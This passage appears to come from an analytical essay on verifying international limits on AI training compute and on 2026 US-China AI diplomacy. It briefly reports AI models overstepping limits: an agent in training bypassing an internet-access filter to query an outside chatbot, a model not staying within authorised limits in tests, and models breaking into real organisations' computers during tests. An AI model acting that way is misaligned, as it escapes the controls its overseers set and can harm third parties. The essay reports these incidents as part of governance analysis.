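| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten report a test that fits this pattern. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre in his sample that used more than 10 MW and missed all four that used less. The sample was small, and nobody had tried to hide the sites from him.

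Electricity records have a similar limit. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it, though the larger site would be difficult to conceal. They give sizes rather than a probability of detection because public information does not show how much intelligence agencies can find. Their figure of 10,000 chips for an unhidden site rests mainly on Clymer's work, so it may underestimate what a well-funded search could find.

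Still, the table shows that MIRI's limit would be hard to verify. A site just large enough for satellites to find reliably could exceed it in three days, and a site that looks like a hospital could do so in a month. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it lets developers get closer to whatever level is dangerous. MIRI chose a low limit to leave a wide safety margin.

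The best way to deal with hidden sites is to keep chips from reaching them. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that were already unaccounted for when the agreement began, and those would gradually wear out. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because developers may be able to spread one training run across many small sites. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known facilities than on controlling new chips or finding hidden sites.

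### Adapting the IAEA's view of a whole state

In a "state evaluation", IAEA analysts assess a whole country by comparing what its government reports, what inspectors collect, and information from elsewhere, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. They use contradictions between these sources to decide where to look next. Krawec has tried to adapt this method to AI by listing 24 tools the analysts use and looking for an equivalent of each.

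Krawec discusses three in detail. The IAEA adds new items to its database of public information twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. An AI version could collect announcements of new models, research papers, patents and shipping records for hardware. She rates it as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates voluntary company reports about incidents, audits and safety tests as moderately feasible, since companies already publish some of this. She rates a complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre as least feasible, because it needs an authority that can demand it.

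The hardware inventory would do the most to enforce a limit on computing, because a cheat is unlikely to announce or voluntarily report a secret training run. The public database would be useful mainly for checking a government's declaration against other evidence.

Suppose a country declares 50,000 chips and inspectors find them all, but factory records show that 52,000 were delivered. A power company's records also show a new customer using a steady 2 MW. The missing chips may have broken, and the customer may be a cold-storage warehouse, but together the two clues justify a visit. If inspectors find the 2,000 chips there, they don't have to prove what the chips were computing, because MIRI's draft makes it a violation to keep that many at an undeclared site.

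Any response to a suspected violation would have to be quick, because 2,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspected cluster, and partial penalties. The IAEA can spend months on such a process because a country usually needs longer than that to build a bomb. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's annual evaluation would often find the violation after the run had finished.

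### What exists, and what is still a design

Much of this technology has yet to leave the drawing board:

| Method | What people have built or tried | What an agreement would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Clymer's 2025 program found every site above 10 MW in its sample | A way to find small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Tracing chips | Epoch linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners | A register that inspectors can check chip by chip |
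| Confidential testing | The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined | Chips that withstand attack by the state that owns them |
| Signed records of training | Developers released a limited open-source version in 2023 | Records that a chip's owner cannot delete or leave out |
| Network monitoring | Researchers published a schematic design in 2026 | Working devices that both governments trust |
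| Re-running declared work | Researchers published methods and some tests for forgeries | Reliable detection of forged records, and computers both sides trust |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit where data enters and leaves a data centre and turn all the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the data, but even a small change in the data produces a different code. Inspectors could later ask the developer for the work behind the traffic and check that the codes match. They could then tell whether the data centre's declarations were true and complete, but not whether the declared work was allowed or whether the country had another data centre.

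Scher and Thiergart write that the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They are still fairly optimistic, because governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. One of the devices closest to use is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

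Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate what governments could verify today and after five years of serious effort. Governments could already verify an agreement to pool chips for a common project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years. The prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons would remain poor, since weapons move around and armies keep them secret. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, while separate monitoring devices might take only months to design, build and install.

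That last estimate looks optimistic beside the unsolved problems listed by Baker and colleagues, who note that accurate monitoring might need millions of sensors, one for every chip. The broad agreement between these reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher each contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues and to one of the others. None of the reports claims that good verification will be achieved without a large effort by governments.

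### Inspecting without learning secrets

A government could refuse inspection to protect model weights, training methods or military work. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between reassurance and exposure.

Harack and colleagues propose that the rivals jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Monitoring equipment at a company's own site would record only hashes of its work. The company would later send the actual code, data and model to the neutral centre, where a program would confirm that they matched the hashes and test whether they broke the rules. Only the result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

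In principle this is a very good answer to the objection, and better than anything the diplomats of 1946 had. But it would be difficult to build a centre that both Washington and Beijing would trust with their best models, because each would suspect the other of hiding a way to steal them. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest using simpler chips for the monitoring equipment, which the two sides could make together, and keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that inspectors have less to see. An army that trains its own models would still be reluctant to send them to such a centre.

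### When better methods outdate the limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly review a limit on computing to keep it up to date as training methods improve. The panel could give new models a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than before. The paper notes that the European Commission can already change the computing threshold in European Union law without a full vote of the parliament.

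Lowering the limit on paper is easy, but inspectors then have to look for smaller sites. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 after two years and about 100 after four, even if chips did not improve. The site would shrink from one that satellites can spot to one that fits in a container.

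Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification could hold back frontier AI while governments prepare defences against the abilities that will eventually spread. That is a reasonable aim if the danger is a cyberattack or an engineered virus, for which defences can improve, but it is much less comforting to anyone who believes, as MIRI does, that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

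MIRI's draft tries to slow the improvement by restricting research, but those restrictions would also have to be verified. Research into better methods can be done on small clusters, and the results are ideas that a person can remember. Scher conceded in his talk that checking such a ban looks hard and called it one of the weak points of the plan. Interviews and whistleblowers may be the best means available, though both are limited in a country that punishes people for speaking.

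### Using and improving finished models

Even a perfectly verified limit on new training would leave existing models in use. A developer can make an existing model more capable with further training, for which MIRI's draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. At the speeds used above, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days, and 100 chips in 29 days. A state could also do harm by running many copies of a model it already has, for example to find weaknesses in another country's computers.

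Most of the hardware methods could cover large-scale use as well as training, because they record what chips do whatever the purpose. To monitor every copy of a model, however, inspectors would have to be sure that its weights never left a guarded data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider strong security around the weights a promising way to do this. Such security cannot help with models that developers have already released publicly, and it would not stop a small group from misusing one on a few chips. An agreement about large data centres can therefore slow the most expensive work, but it cannot cover all use of AI.

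### No accepted measure of safety

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors used neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) and say there is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by AI before it happens. Researchers can study what goes on inside a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

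A limit on computing partly avoids this difficulty, since inspectors can count chips and estimate operations without judging whether a model is dangerous. Negotiators have to make that judgement earlier, when they set the limit. If they choose badly, countries could obey the limit and still build dangerous models, or give up useful, harmless ones.

The problem is much worse for agreements that set safety standards, as Altman's forum would. Confidential computing might let inspectors prove that a company tested the right model, that nobody altered the test, and that the model passed. But they could not prove that the model is safe, because the test may have missed the danger or the model may behave differently outside the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors could still be unable to prove safety even if engineers solved all the security problems.

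## What governments and companies have done so far

Engineers can design a monitoring device, but the owner of a data centre has to let somebody install it. The best evidence of whether companies and governments would agree is how they have behaved when restraint was against their immediate interests. Statements are weak evidence, because a company can call for caution and carry on as before. A public pledge is a little better, since breaking it is embarrassing. Stopping a training run or turning down sales is stronger evidence, because it costs money at once and few companies would do it without a reason.

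It also matters whether a party makes its restraint depend on its rivals. A company that stops whatever its rivals do presumably expects to gain from stopping. A company that offers to stop only if the others do may be in a stag hunt, where an agreement could help it. Or it may be making an excuse for continuing.

### Companies that paused, and one that withdrew its promise

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise was easy to keep while models were weak, and Anthropic withdrew it when it was becoming likely to matter. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July described the same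 pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI nevertheless twice paused some of its work unilaterally. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced that it had stopped one stage of training its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its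 authorised limits.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the computers of three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then suspended its riskiest training environments for several weeks.

As far as is known, neither company asked its rivals to stop first. In a pure prisoner's dilemma nobody would stop alone, so the companies must have had something to gain. An obvious explanation is that a developer whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, whatever its competitors do. The August pause also did little to set OpenAI back in the race, because it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model so far, on 3 September. Stopping for two weeks to fix a fault that could ruin the company does not show that it would stop for much longer to protect everybody else.

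In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. One company's pledge did lead to another's, as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

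On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no Chinese company signed it.

| Act in 2026 | What it cost | Whether it depended on rivals |
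|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause (February) | Some reputation | Yes; a pause now depends on its lead |
| Employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Very little | Yes; they say nobody can easily slow down alone |
| OpenAI and Anthropic suspend some training (August) | Weeks of work | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators (September) | Some secrecy, once the evaluators arrive | Anthropic went first; OpenAI matched it |
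| OpenAI pauses training again and shelves a release (September) | Work and sales | No |
| Six companies sign the White House accord (September) | Little so far | All six accepted the same terms |

### What happens to access when the supplier changes its mind

The US government has acted more forcefully on who may use American AI than on how safely companies build it. In June, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models altogether, so American customers lost access too.

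The order was a real-world test of trading access for restraint. It showed that a government can withdraw access within days, which a supplier of reactors or chips cannot do. But the foreign customers had not broken any agreement, and a country has less reason to keep the rules if it can lose access anyway.

Suppose access to American models is worth 100 to a country, which has a 95 percent chance of keeping it if it complies and a 20 percent chance if it cheats. Complying is then worth 75 more than cheating. If arbitrary orders from Washington cut the 95 percent chance to 70 percent, the difference falls to 50. A country that had to give up 60 to comply would comply in the first case and cheat in the second. Altman's forum would therefore have to bind Washington as well as the countries that use American models.

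China seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent had reason to play down the sales because they are controversial in Washington. If he is right, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on the United States later, which makes any future offer of American chips less valuable as a reward.

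China may also start to restrict foreign access to its models. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreigners' use of the most capable ones, while the United States has been exploring limits on American companies' use of models that Chinese developers publish. If both went ahead, other countries would find it harder to turn to a second supplier, and each power could demand more in return for access, though not necessarily the same things.

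### The United Nations, and China's own proposal

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointments. The panel assesses evidence and reports once a year, but it does not recommend policies, carry out inspections or deal with military AI. It could still help with a problem described in game theory, that each leader has to believe the other is worried. An assessment by scientists from both countries would be harder to dismiss as a trick than a statement by either government. The American vote suggests that the US government places little value on this.

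On 23 September Altman and Amodei, the heads of two competing companies, briefed the Security Council about the risks of AI. They were warning the governments best placed to restrain them, but the briefing did not commit the companies or the governments to anything.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai and would help developing countries use AI. Like Altman's forum, it would offer them access through a body that the supplier had shaped. China has a clear motive, since a country that adopts Chinese models and standards is likely to buy more from China. A poor country might benefit from having two rival offers, and would have little reason to accept strict inspection from either.

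Beijing has shown much less interest in slowing down. The *Global Times* rejected Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. It belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, though its articles are not government statements. Before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi himself said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, which is not an offer to stop.

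### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration. The talks brought no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments agreed to try again two years later.

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up an AI safety protocol, and that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

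Officials held preparatory talks in September. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles for emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Economic officials then met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

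Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first written result. The two governments published separate texts. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main passages. The Chinese text is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

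| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Limits on AI | None | None |
| Inspection | None | None |

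The substance is almost identical, so officials probably agreed on the wording and let each side choose the name. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using the term "AI".

Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far beyond human ability, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. This difference is harmless in a document that limits nothing, but it would be serious in a treaty, where a ban on superintelligence could be read as covering either something nobody has built or chatbots.

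Both governments promised to set up the incident channel but gave no date. The Greek site InfoCom pointed out that they also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what they would have to tell each other.

### Shenzhen and the promise nobody wrote down

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what the United States wanted from the talks. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department put new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

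Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, with no specific mention of the military (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both accounts).

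Bessent's own statements do not quite match either. He said that humans must take part in "any" military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing its own target. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under that last version, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to pick their targets. Lawyers would spend months on such a difference, but there is no text for them to work on.

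Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Outsiders would find it very hard to verify, because satellite images can reveal a missile but not whether an officer thought about a computer's advice or simply pressed a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people. He said China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents.

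The American armed forces have similar ambitions. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Neither government is publicly known to have cancelled a weapon because of the Shenzhen understanding.

In one respect, Shenzhen was a step back from November 2024. When Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting. But that agreement covered much less than Shenzhen did, and it was easy to keep because neither government wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war.

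### How far Trump would accept limits

Trump has said different things about AI rules to different audiences. In a phone call broadcast at a conference in September, he dismissed fears that AI would take over as "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 13 September he said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China and that winning would help deal with the risks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

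In early November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, President Donald Trump told the television programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails." But he said he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* in The Indian Express.

At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called there for the two countries to coordinate on safety. But after the meeting Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a press conference the next day, he announced "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

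These remarks are more consistent than they look. Trump has consistently refused anything that might end America's lead or let an international body tell it what to do. He has not ruled out limits that would bind China equally and that the two governments would run themselves. MIRI's draft takes that form, although its limits are very strict. A small agreement between the two powers would fit what Trump has said much better than an agency open to every country.

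His claim that China has no guardrails is wrong as it stands. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. But those rules mainly restrict what a chatbot may say, and they do little to slow frontier training. A president who thinks the other side is completely unrestrained has a strong reason to race, and talks could at least correct that belief.

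### The hotline of 1963

The September agreement reminded many people of the direct link between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, calls the new channel "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline. The comparison is useful, but it makes the AI channel look more advanced than it is.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union bicycle messenger to send home. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct communications link. An annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the machines at each end. The link opened ten weeks later, on 30 August. By 4 December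 2026, ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government that took part had publicly announced that the AI channel was working.

A hotline is about as self-enforcing as an agreement can be, because neither side has to give up weapons or reveal secrets to keep it open, and each wants the other to believe it in a crisis. For the same reasons, it shows little about whether they would accept limits. The superpowers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, but they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis probably helped bring about both the treaty and the hotline. They did not limit their missiles until 1972 or allow inspections of each other's missile bases until 1988.

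Messages also help most when the other side can check them. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to help the ship. Soviet forces nearby could see that the aircraft were not heading for a battle. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, an American president could say that nobody had ordered the attack, but Chinese officials might have no way to check.

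A government might not know about an incident until the company told it, and could not warn anyone before then. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its computers on the 16th, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within hours would therefore make the channel much more useful, and each country could adopt one without the other's agreement.

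Another agreement between the superpowers, made in 1971, might be a better model. Each promised to notify the other at once if an accident with a nuclear weapon could start a war. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest the regular talks between the American and Chinese armed forces about accidents at sea as a further precedent. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

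Even so, China cancelled the talks on accidents at sea in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Either side can break off contact to punish the other over an unrelated dispute, so the AI channel could close just when a crisis made it necessary.

The military talks are going fairly well. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In September the two governments promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but they were still working on it in early December, slowed by disagreements within the American administration. Trump and Xi are due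 to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Sincere talks and tactical ones

Both governments have reasons to talk even if they never intend to accept a limit. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China may hope that a friendlier relationship will lead Washington to loosen its controls on chips. Both leaders can also show voters, allies or investors that they are dealing with the danger.

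They also have sincere reasons. China Daily quotes a Chinese expert, Teng, who compares the talks to the nuclear risk reduction of the Cold War and calls cooperation "responsible self-protection". He would limit it to shared dangers such as AI-enabled crime and attacks by groups outside any government's control. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes a similar case for practical cooperation alongside competition. Neither argument requires the two countries to trust each other, since each would be protecting itself.

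A government's agreement to talks is weak evidence that it is sincere, because tactical governments would also agree. Suppose a government is equally likely to be sincere or tactical, and that a sincere one would agree to talks 95 percent of the time and a tactical one 80 percent of the time. Agreement then raises the chance that it is sincere only from 50 to 54 percent. Admitting inspectors to data centres is stronger evidence. If a sincere government would do so half the time and a tactical one 5 percent of the time, admitting them raises the chance of sincerity from 50 to 91 percent. Refusal lowers it only to about 34 percent, because a sincere government may also refuse for fear of exposing its secrets.

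These invented numbers illustrate why a single foreign inspector in a frontier data centre would be much stronger evidence than another summit. Neither government is known to have offered the other that kind of access.

A government may also be unable to do what its leader wants. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The delay over the military memorandum could reflect bad faith, or only disagreement among American officials.

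Motives can also change. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA negotiations for largely tactical reasons, but a decade later it was drafting the NPT with the United States.
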